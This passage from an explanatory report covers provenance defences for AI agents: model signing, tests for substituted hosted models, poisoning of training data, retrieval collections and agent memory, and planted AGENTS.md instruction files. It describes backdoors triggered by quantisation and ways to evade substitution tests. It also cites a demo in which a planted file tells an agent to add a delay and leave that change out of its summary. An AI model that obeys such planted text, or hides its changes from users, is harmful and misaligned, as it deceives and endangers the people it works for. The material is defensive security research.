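Approving packages takes the most effort. According to Bloom's figures, reported by Adebayo, agents install nearly 350 packages a month on some developers' machines, or about 16 each working day, not counting their dependencies. If the firm keeps the lockfile after each job, previously approved versions could pass automatically, but an agent working overnight would have to wait for someone to approve anything new. A written policy can be applied immediately, but it will also let through a well-disguised malicious package.

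The procedure suits packages and skills, but not the code of remote tools, which the client never holds.

### What restricted discovery costs

Nobody seems to have tested the same agent on the same tasks with open search and then with an approved list, so it is unknown how much the list reduces task success. Singla and colleagues have designed tests with approved lists but haven't run them yet.

Research on hand-picked skills suggests that an agent limited to a few good ones might often do about as well as one with access to thousands. *SkillSeek* (2026) cites a benchmark of 89 tasks in which hand-picked skills raised success by 16.2% on average, while bundles of four or more raised it by only 5.9%. It also cites a study of 49 public skills for software engineering, of which 39 made no difference and 7 brought meaningful gains. But somebody has to identify the useful skills, which probably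 differ for each kind of work.

Averages also hide the tasks for which open discovery matters most. A firm that receives an invoice in an unusual file format may need an unreviewed package, and might otherwise have to leave the job undone. Remote servers often stop working, as the tests on Smithery showed, and an agent that can search may find a replacement the same day. Approved lists also favour established publishers, because a better new tool has to wait for review.

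If an agent can't install a library, it may write its own code instead. Opus did not use the expected package in 34 of the 180 runs that Sharma and colleagues made without their check, even though nothing stopped it from using one. Writing its own code is sensible for a simple task, but a PDF reader that an agent wrote in ten minutes could have flaws that a widely used library fixed years ago, and no registry will report them.

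A firm could set the restrictions according to the data each component can access. The bookkeeper's agent might search freely for an exchange-rate tool, because the tool needs only a date and a currency, but need approval for any tool that reads invoices. A badly chosen exchange-rate tool would reveal little about the firm's customers, though it could still put wrong amounts in the accounts.

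## Tests of whether a model is the one that was chosen

An agent may find its tools during a task, but somebody usually chooses its model beforehand, so there is time to record the choice. If a firm downloads the model's weights, it can compare them with that record before every run. If the model is hosted, the firm has to judge from the replies, or from evidence the provider supplies, whether the provider is still serving the same model.

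### Signatures on downloaded models

A downloaded model is a folder of files. The weights of a large model usually fill several of them, and others hold the configuration, which describes the network's structure, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Altering only the tokenizer could change how the model processes every prompt, and checking a signature on the weights alone would not detect the change.

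OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) treats a model's folder as one unit. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. To verify the model, the user's software hashes the files again, compares the hashes with the manifest and checks that the signature came from the expected signer.

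The publisher can sign a model with an ordinary key, a company certificate or one of Sigstore's short-lived certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training job sign the model as soon as training ends and record the signature in a public log, where the company can watch for models that a rogue employee releases in its name. OpenSSF advises checking the signature when someone uploads the model, deploys it or uses it to make another model.

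Some model hubs have adopted the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA instructs users to download the public certificate from its own servers, so a compromised server could give a first-time user a false certificate along with a false model. Google's Kaggle built a prototype that signs each model with the uploader's Kaggle identity, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). That signature would expose a fake "Meta" account to a user who knows the real account's name. Sigstore's announcement mentioned Hugging Face, the best-known public hub, only as a site that could integrate the signing library.

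### Model names that strangers can register

Without a signature or a hash, a program often identifies a model only by its author and name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that this is unsafe on Hugging Face, because anyone could register an author's name after the author deleted their account.

When an author deletes the account that hosts a model, the model disappears, and programs that request it fail until a stranger registers the name and uploads something else under it. The problem is harder to notice when the author transfers the model to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody updates them. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect stops and the programs receive the stranger's files.

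Saraf and Balassiano looked for such names in Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that offers selected Hugging Face models for deployment. They found models that Google still marked as verified although the authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own server, and deployed it through Vertex AI. The code gave them access to the container running the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source repositories that referred to names a stranger could register, which shows that these projects were exposed but not that any were attacked.

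Google received a report of the problem in February 2025 and then began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared. A disappearance can still go undetected for up to a day, and the scans protect only people who deploy through Google.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend fetching an exact commit, which Hugging Face's libraries allow through a `revision` parameter. A stranger's new repository would not contain that commit, so the download should fail. The parameter also accepts branch and tag names, but the owner can point those to different files. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano suggest keeping a scanned copy of the model in the firm's own storage. This also keeps the agent running if the original disappears.

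### What to pin besides the weights

Two firms can run identical weights and get different behaviour, because several other things affect what the model reads and how it computes.

| Part | What can change without a pin | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, which arranges the conversation into the text the model reads | The model may confuse instructions with data, or read an added instruction | The repository's commit, or a hash of the template |
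| Loading code, which some models need | New code runs on the firm's machine | The commit of the code, which may be in another repository |
| Quantised copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits | The model may become less accurate or behave differently | A hash of the exact copy the firm runs |
| Serving software and settings | Rounding, sampling and length limits | The software version and a settings file |

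Quantisation needs particular care because the original publisher's signature doesn't match the smaller copy's files, and the people who make that copy are often not the ones who trained the model. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes a signed record that links the copy to the original. It would contain the hashes of both versions, the quantisation tool used and the size of the rounding errors in each layer.

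Unusually large errors in a quantised copy might reveal tampering. But Sharif describes an attack in which a model looks benign at full precision and behaves maliciously once quantised, and cites research that reported an 88.7% success rate. If ordinary rounding brings out the malicious behaviour, the signed record would be accurate and the errors could look normal, so a firm has to test the copy it will run.

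Testing may still miss a backdoor, behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. An attacker can insert one through the training data, and Sharif cites a finding that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to compromise a language model of any size. The backdoor is then in the weights before anyone signs them, so the signature will be valid, as it was for xz, and every later check will confirm that the user has the model the publisher signed. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) acknowledges that signers may make false claims about a model. Users decide which signers to trust, and can withdraw that trust if a claim proves false.

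### Aliases and snapshots of hosted models

Providers of hosted models commonly offer two kinds of name. An alias, such as the invented `ledger-large-latest`, points to whichever version the provider currently recommends. A dated snapshot, such as `ledger-large-2026-03-31`, is supposed to stay the same until the provider retires it. With the alias, the bookkeeper's agent gets improvements automatically, but it may handle invoices differently on Monday than it did on Friday. The snapshot lets the firm test a new version before switching.

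The firm's only assurance that a snapshot stays the same is the provider's promise, which may not cover everything that affects the replies. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without changing the advertised name: switching to a smaller model when demand is high, quantising the weights, shortening the context, reducing the reasoning budget or returning a stored answer to a similar request. These changes may not be visible in a single reply, but a large enough collection may show a difference.

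### Comparing two sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether a provider is serving the chosen model. An auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the provider's service, then compares the two sets of replies. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the sets will differ even if the model is the same. The auditor therefore tests whether they differ more than chance would explain.

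Suppose the prompt is "The invoice will be", each reply is three words long, and the auditor collects three replies from each source:

| Trusted copy | Provider's service |
|---|---|
| due on Friday | paid on Friday |
| due on Monday | paid in full |
| due next Friday | paid in March |

The auditor scores a pair of replies by counting the positions at which they have the same word. "Due on Friday" and "due on Monday" match at two positions. Among the trusted copy's replies, the three pairs score 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67. The provider's pairs score 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.33. Of the nine pairs with one reply from each source, only three have any match, and the average is 0.44. The distance between the sources is then

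1.67 + 1.33 − 2 × 0.44 ≈ 2.11.

The distance is large when replies resemble others from the same source more than they resemble replies from the other source. To judge whether 2.11 is large enough to suggest different models, the auditor divides the six replies into two groups of three in all ten possible ways and computes the distance for each. The real division gives the largest distance, and the next largest is 1.00. If both sources were the same model, the real division would give the largest distance about one time in ten, so the result suggests that the models differ but is too weak to justify accusing a provider.

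Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists, and they set the false-alarm rate at 5%. The differences included quantised weights and watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a provider hides in the text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision ones, but it could often detect only 42 steps of further training.

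In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that served four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions, and used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could alter the replies.

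Those endpoints and models are now out of date, and a flag didn't show the cause, which might have been quantisation, a different sampling method or a mistake by the provider. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclosed this connection and said that no provider saw the results before publication.

Nobody outside the provider has a trusted copy of a closed model. But the bookkeeper's firm could collect replies in the week it approves the model and compare later replies with those. This method, which applies trust on first use to behaviour, could reveal that a snapshot had changed, but not whether the firm received the advertised model in the first place.

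### Partial substitution and honest changes

Later work found that the test was easier to evade than the first results suggested. In experiments with quantised versions of smaller models, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power, its chance of detecting a substitution, was below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05, about what guessing would achieve at a 5% false-alarm rate. The paper also examined providers that send only a random share of requests to a substitute, which reduces the difference between the two sets of replies.

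The same work found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, because the serving software differed. *CertClaim* (2026) similarly criticizes several newer tests for comparing the service with the claimed model in a single configuration. If an honest provider changes its system prompt or sampling settings, the change can look like a different model.

Making a test more tolerant of honest changes also makes it miss more dishonest ones. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that, with 200 requests, tests adjusted to accept legitimate settings had no power to detect a provider that answered 10% of requests with the wrong model.

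*API-TAIL* tries to separate the two kinds of change by scoring how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. A higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, shifts the scores of the whole batch. A substitute model produces individual replies that remain surprising whatever temperature the auditor assumes. To calculate the scores, the auditor needs the claimed model's probabilities, which are easiest to get if the weights are public.

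For agents, tool choices may be better evidence of a model's identity than text. *AgentProv* (2026) repeatedly offers a model several tools that do the same job and records which it picks. The model's bias towards certain tools, which made tool descriptions so easy to exploit, serves here as a fingerprint. The test distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tested. But *CertClaim* points out that a new system prompt could change these choices too.

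Reported false-alarm rates can hide this problem. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests resellers that pass requests on to other companies' models. It counts a false alarm only when the test rejects the claimed model running in the reference configuration. Rejecting a reseller that used the right model with different settings would not count, so a firm should investigate an alarm before it ends a contract.

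A cooperating provider can supply better evidence than the model's output text. With *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, the provider sends a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier with the same weights repeats the calculations and compares the results. In the published tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. The method suits a firm that rents computers to run a model with public weights. Song notes that customers of closed models have neither the weights nor the hidden prompts that the verifier needs.

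### Repeating a training run

If a model's build were reproducible, somebody else could repeat the training from the same data and code and get identical weights. Ordinary training doesn't allow this, because computers round the result of nearly every calculation, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000 + 0.4, it rounds 1000.4 to 1000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. Graphics processors (GPUs) divide long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different models of GPU divide them differently. The small rounding differences accumulate over a training run and produce different weights.

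In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model so that others can repeat the training exactly. Their software, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every supported machine, including ordinary processors and chips from NVIDIA and Apple. It also standardizes how the hardware combines multiplication with addition, handles numbers very close to zero and generates random numbers. The order of the training data depends only on the run's settings, so it stays the same if the number of machines changes.

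Few people could repeat the whole run, which took 48 GPUs about a month. Donaghy and colleagues therefore divided the audit into 80,957 training steps. They published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An auditor can replay a step on a single machine by running the cluster's parallel calculations one after another, then compare the result with the published hash.

Checking a small sample of steps gives little protection against a backdoor. In the main phase of training, each step processed about 4.7 million tokens, so 250 documents of ordinary length could fit into a single step. An auditor who checked 1,000 random steps would have only a 1.2% chance of checking that step. The scheme relies on many auditors who together cover the whole run.

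Full coverage would show that nobody trained the model on undisclosed data. A poisoned document in the published data would still pass every replay, but people could at least search the data for it. People also have to trust or check RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary.

Making training repeatable slowed it by a factor of 5.2. On six machines with eight GPUs each, ordinary software processed 1.14 million tokens a second and the repeatable version processed 217,500. The released run also computed a hash after every step, which lowered the speed to 169,400 tokens a second, 6.7 times slower than the ordinary software. Donaghy and colleagues trained the model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it did worse on benchmarks. Work continues on number formats that need less computation, and *CertiSum* (2026) covers bit-identical training with 4-bit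 numbers across different platforms.

### Repeating a reply

A model that always picks the most probable next token should give the same reply to the same prompt every time, but hosted models often don't. A server handles many customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can reverse their ranking, and every later token may then differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such variation in token probabilities across several GPU types and batch sizes.

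Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect in September 2025. With random sampling turned off, they sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. They then rewrote the model's main operations so that the arithmetic for one request no longer depended on the others in its batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

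*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that produced bit-identical results across three generations of NVIDIA GPUs for the linear layers, where most of a model's multiplications take place.

If a model's replies are repeatable, anyone who has the weights, the full prompt and the settings can rerun a request and require an exact match. The test then doesn't have to allow for small differences that could hide a substituted model. Customers of a closed model can't run this test because the provider keeps the weights secret.

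### Signed replies and proofs of computation

A provider could sign each reply. In Sharif's draft proposal, the signature covers hashes of the prompt, the reply and the model's weights. The customer could then detect a reseller's changes to a reply, and would have evidence in a dispute. But the provider could run a cheaper model and still sign the hash of the advertised weights. Hardware attestation could tie the signature to the program that ran, if the customer trusts the chip's maker. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed each output in this way, and the draft expired in October without becoming a standard.

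A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the provider. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that works like a hash. With each reply, it can then supply a proof that those weights produced the reply from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the whole calculation.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented such a system in November. Sable proves whole replies, including the random choice of each token and the decision to stop. On one GPU, it proved a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, a public model, in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. That proof was 135 MiB, and one processor core took 19 seconds to check it. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

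These proofs need exact arithmetic, so Sable runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. With random sampling off, that version picked the same next token as the usual 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored up to 1.7 points lower on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version to prove its replies. About 20,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits public models.

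Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026, does hide them. Solberg describes it as proving replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, also in a whole-number version. By default, each proof covers one token and assumes the model always picks the most probable token. *Maverick* (2026), a rival method with a similar name, cites 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt and about 21 seconds to check it.

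*Maverick* has the customer's computer check the server's multiplications during the conversation, so the server does no work beyond running the model. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the customer stores only 3.3 GB. Most checks of this kind rely on a shortcut. Suppose the server has to multiply the table of weights with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the input (5, 6). The right answer is (17, 39). Beforehand, the customer secretly adds twice the first row to the second, which gives (5, 8). Multiplying that by the input gives 5 × 5 + 8 × 6 = 73, and combining the server's answers in the same way should give the same total: 2 × 17 + 39 = 73. If the server had returned (17, 40), the total would be 74. The customer multiplies one row by the input instead of two, and the saving grows with the table.

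Song objects that providers don't serve a whole-number version of the model. FlashProve-Next therefore checks the provider's normal calculations, allowing for rounding. The provider commits to everything that shapes the reply, including the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. This commitment is close to a full lockfile for a hosted model. After each reply, the system selects random pieces of the calculation, and the provider proves that they were correct.

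The number of pieces checked determines how much cheating can go unnoticed. If half of the calculation is wrong, each randomly chosen piece has a one in two chance of missing the problem, so 105 pieces all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would almost certainly fail. But this default setting does not guarantee that smaller amounts will be caught, so a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. To lower the limit to a tenth, the provider has to prove 2,073 pieces in total instead of 315, which takes about 6.6 times the work. Song's main full test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time.

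Other methods are faster but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a small part of it for inspection. An older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a reply from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method depends on an experimental finding that different models leave distinguishable traces, and an attacker might find a way around that. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers and reports a run with a 70-billion-parameter model.

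A firm can discourage partial substitution by demanding proofs for only a sample of replies. Suppose a provider serves the whole-number version of a public model and secretly answers 10% of requests with a cheaper model. The firm keeps all the replies and later demands proofs for 22 of them, chosen at random. The chance that at least one came from the wrong model is 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%, and the provider couldn't produce a valid proof for it. At Sable's price for long requests, the 22 proofs would cost about $1.40. The provider must not be able to predict which replies the firm will choose, and the contract has to treat a missing proof as a failure.

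## Tests of provenance for retrieved content

The bookkeeper's firm could prove which model handled its invoices and still enter the wrong amounts, because the model took the exchange rate from a web page. A language model processes the user's request and any retrieved text as one stream of tokens, so either can affect what it does next. If the page contains a sentence telling the agent to forward the invoices, the agent may do it. The page is therefore as much a dependency as the PDF library, but no package manager lists it because nobody installs it.

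How far a firm can pin such text depends on where it is kept:

| Source of the text | Can the firm freeze it? | What freshness costs |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed document collection, such as tax guidance | Yes, as a snapshot with a hash for every file | Somebody has to check and admit each amendment |
| A live web page | Only as a copy from one moment | A new copy has had no review, and an old one may be wrong |
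| The agent's own stored memory | Yes, but then it stops learning | Each new entry is an unreviewed change |

### Web data that changes after listing

The best-known test of changing web data is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which studied ten image datasets whose publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, with a caption or a name for each image. Anyone who downloads the dataset later gets whatever those addresses serve that day. If a domain name expires, a stranger can buy it and replace its images. At 2023 prices, control of at least 0.01% of each dataset would have cost $60 a year or less. The study concerns data for training models, but an agent that works from a saved list of links has the same problem.

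To find out whether anyone would have received the replacements, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and few other files. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, though their server returned only error messages. On their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images in a dataset of about 400 million and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the image they targeted in 60% of cases. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

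Publishing a hash with each image's address stops the attack, because a replaced image no longer matches. Six of the datasets added hashes after the team reported the problem. But the check also rejects an image that its owner has resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected 62% of the surviving images, nearly all of them probably harmless. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it.

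Two older datasets already had hashes when the study began. Of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked the hashes, so for most users nothing enforced the pin, as with the coding agents in Plugin4Shell.

A snapshot can also preserve an attack. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but Wikipedia's official copies, which many training datasets use, keep whatever each article contained when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues could predict that moment to within about half an hour for most articles. They estimated that an attacker who edited just beforehand could have put malicious text into the copies of 6.5% of English articles, ignoring limits such as bans on the attacker's accounts.

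Their remedy resembles the waiting period for new packages. Wikipedia would copy an article, hold the copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. About half of reverted edits are undone within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the copy. The text would be a day old, which is fine for an encyclopedia but might not be for exchange rates.

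### Poisoned document collections

Many firms give an agent a collection of documents to search, and the software passes the best-matching passages to the model. An attacker who can add a document to the collection can influence the answers without changing the model.

Yingyan He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested this on British building regulations, where a wrong width for an escape stair could lead to deaths. Most of the 150 test questions had answers that can be checked against a stated value. With five false passages per question, the system gave the attacker's answer to 33 of the questions (22%). The false answers also sounded confident. Poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but lowered the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3 points.

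One defence used a manifest of official documents and their hashes. The search software withheld passages from any document not in the manifest, which could reduce the attack's success rate to zero without anyone judging the documents' content. Accuracy on clean questions did not measurably fall in the main configuration, but it fell 32 points in a variant that handled another part of the index differently.

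The manifest had a gap because LightRAG, the software in the test, also builds a graph of the things the documents mention, with a short description of each but no record of which document the description came from. When Yingyan He left a genuine amendment out of the manifest, its wording still reached the model through the graph in 14 of the 16 measurable cases. The poison had reached the model the same way. A firm should therefore check documents before it builds the index, because a filter on the original passages doesn't cover summaries made from them.

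Yingyan He's manifest had hashes but no signature. Signing it, as some publishers do for models, would let every agent in a firm confirm who approved the snapshot, but the agents would keep applying the old rule until somebody signed each amendment. The signature also wouldn't show which edition governs a particular building. The test included two questions about that, and the system didn't name the right document for either, even with a clean collection.

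The alternative is to judge the passages themselves. Another defence in the same test checked each answer against its cited evidence. It met the target for stopping attacks mainly by refusing to answer 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and it lowered accuracy on clean questions by up to 74 points. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports a much better result for a filter that examines passages after the search. The filter removed at least 95% of poisoned passages on average and at most 10% of good ones, and attacks succeeded in 0.8% to 8.0% of cases, depending on the question set.

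Success rates like these leave out some of the harm. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. Some defences made the model give the attacker's answer where it hadn't before, and the ranking of the defences depended on how the researchers scored the answers.

### Pages that change between a check and an action

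A live page can change during the task. Suppose the agent opens a supplier's account page, confirms the bank details and then tells a payment tool to pay "the account on file". If somebody edits the page between the check and the payment, the money goes to an account the agent never checked. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), whose *Mind the Gap* shares its title with the comparison of SBOM generators described earlier, looked for such gaps in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They kept the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls and judged by hand that 56 of them could contain the flaw. Then they tried three defences:

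- They rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53.
- A monitor watched for risky pairs of tool calls. It recognised 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those that the agent planned.
- They merged risky pairs into a single tool, so that the model no longer had to think between the check and the action. In the messaging tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

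All three together reduced the share of completed runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks out of 66. The shorter gap is the more useful gain, but nobody attacked the agent in these tests, so they measure only opportunities for an attack. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

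If the agent's client saves a page and uses only the saved copy, the text can't change between being checked and being used. For example, if the agent passes the payment tool the account number it checked, a later edit to the page has no effect. Saving a copy doesn't work when the action depends on the current state of something else, such as whether a hotel room is still free. In that case, the site has to check availability and book the room in one step.

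A saved copy still doesn't show who wrote the page. Content credentials, a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach a signed record to a file such as a photograph or document. The record can name the publisher and list later edits, and a hash ties it to the file. When editing software crops an image, it can add a new signed entry, so in principle a reader could accept the harmless changes that made so many of Carlini and colleagues' hashes fail. But this works only if every program that handles the file supports the format, and many programs delete such records when they copy a file. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and an agent that rejected every file without one would have few files left to use. The standard also leaves readers to judge whether the publisher is right.

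### False entries in an agent's memory

Many agents save notes from one job for use in the next. The bookkeeper's agent might store a note that a supplier prefers to be paid in dollars. If a false note gets in, the agent may retrieve it in every later job that resembles the one it came from.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a very simple attack. A model wrote plain false statements, such as one that the user had 15 playlists on Spotify when the user had 20. The statements contained no instructions, and nobody tuned them to the search system. When they made up 1.2% of the memory, the agent's accuracy on an established memory test fell from 85% to 30%. The memory software screened every new entry for malicious content, and on a separate test this screening had caught 83% of hidden instructions, but it accepted all 360 false statements. Karunanidhi argues that a better screen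 wouldn't help, because detecting the false statement about playlists would require knowing how many the user has.

The software also attached a source record to each entry, marking what the user typed as trusted and anything from tools, web pages or other agents as untrusted. When the agent searched its memory, the software lowered the scores of untrusted entries. At the original setting, this penalty could outweigh a similarity advantage of up to 0.175, but the false statements imitated the wording of likely questions and had an advantage of 0.32, and the defence made no detectable difference.

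Karunanidhi then raised the penalty to 0.245, in a formula where similarity could contribute at most 0.45. Suppose the bookkeeper asks which account a supplier uses. The right answer came from an invoice, so it is untrusted, and its similarity to the question is 0.9. An irrelevant remark that the bookkeeper once typed about the supplier has a similarity of 0.4. Leaving out any other terms in the formula, the scores are

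- for the invoice: 0.45 × 0.9 − 0.245 = 0.16
- for the remark: 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18

and the irrelevant remark ranks higher. In a test where the answers came from trusted sources and most untrusted entries were harmless, the higher penalty raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. In another, where the answers themselves came from untrusted sources, the agent retrieved the right evidence for none of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. An agent that handles invoices is close to that case, since nearly everything it needs to remember comes from outside the firm.

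Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places in the search results for untrusted entries, but hasn't tested this. The record of an entry's source also has to survive rewriting. If the agent summarises a web page and saves the summary as its own note, a carelessly designed system will label the note as trusted. Karunanidhi cites a proof by Louck that no defence based on an entry's content or derivation history is sound against this laundering, and that the system has to permanently record the origin when it first writes the entry.

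Other tests suggest the weakness is general. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tested five memory systems on 155 long tasks, each spread over several sessions. Attackers could poison all five, with widely varying effects. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), six classes of attack succeeded about half the time on average against two agents. Agents that read and wrote memory more freely were easier to poison.

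A firm can save a copy of an agent's memory before each job and restore it after an attack, but this erases everything the agent has learned since the copy was made. If each entry had a record of its source, the firm could delete only the entries that came from the page used in the attack.

### Planted instruction files

Coding agents treat some text as standing instructions. For example, when OpenAI's Codex starts in a folder, it looks for a file named `AGENTS.md` and follows the instructions in it. A developer normally writes that file, or at least reads it before trusting the project.

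In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described such a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. It looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it led the agent to try to install `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious. Forever's software blocked the installation. The company then ran the original file in an isolated virtual machine, where Codex fetched and ran the malware, and also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. In *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Markovic (2026) writes that Codex installed the malware, but it did so only in the virtual machine, not on the customer's computer.

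A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and can choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but not before they open `AGENTS.md`, because it is plain text. Forever demonstrated this kind of delivery with a page it controlled. Nobody knows how the customer's copy arrived, though a website is a likely source. Forever, which sells protection against such attacks, reports that about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder.

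A malicious package can plant the same kind of file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates a Go library that checks whether it is running inside Codex and, if so, writes an `AGENTS.md`. The file contains instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. A lockfile could have pinned the library but would have no entry for a file the library creates later.

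Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents behaved as designed. That seems too pessimistic. Windows and macOS already mark files that a browser downloads, and an agent could refuse to follow instructions in a marked file. It could also keep a hash of each instruction file that the user has approved and ask the user about any new or changed file. Checking for the mark would miss the file that NVIDIA's library wrote, because no browser downloaded it, but checking the hashes would catch it.

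In these cases, knowing the file's true origin would have exposed the attack, but text can be dangerous even when its origin is what it appears to be. Many companies publish a file named `llms.txt` on their websites to guide language models. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies and found 8,265 such files. On 120 of the sites, a file pointed to a package or domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and put harmless test packages there, and a machine ran one within an hour.

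A content credential or a signed snapshot of those files would have been valid, because the companies had published them and nobody had altered them. The mistake was in the text, and the danger came from an agent that treated a company's page as a reason to run code. Valid provenance does not make the links inside a skill safe either, since a stranger may later take over a link that an honest author wrote.

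### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Some systems let the agent read untrusted text but restrict what that text can cause the agent to do. This defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into something the model will read. Confinement applies the same approach to a signed tool that may be hostile.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not what the tools return. It writes a short program, which for the bookkeeper might fetch the rates page, extract the dollar rate, multiply each invoice by it and enter the results. A second, quarantined model extracts the rate from the page but can't call any tools. If the page contains an order to email the invoices to a stranger, the order isn't carried out because the program has no step that sends email. The software that runs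 the program also tracks where each value came from and can block a call that would send private data to the wrong person.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When data is combined, the result takes the stricter label. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner, but the planner can choose to read it. After that, FIDES treats everything the planner does as influenced by untrusted text and blocks consequential actions such as payments. A separate model can instead answer a narrow question about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker little room to pass instructions to the planner.

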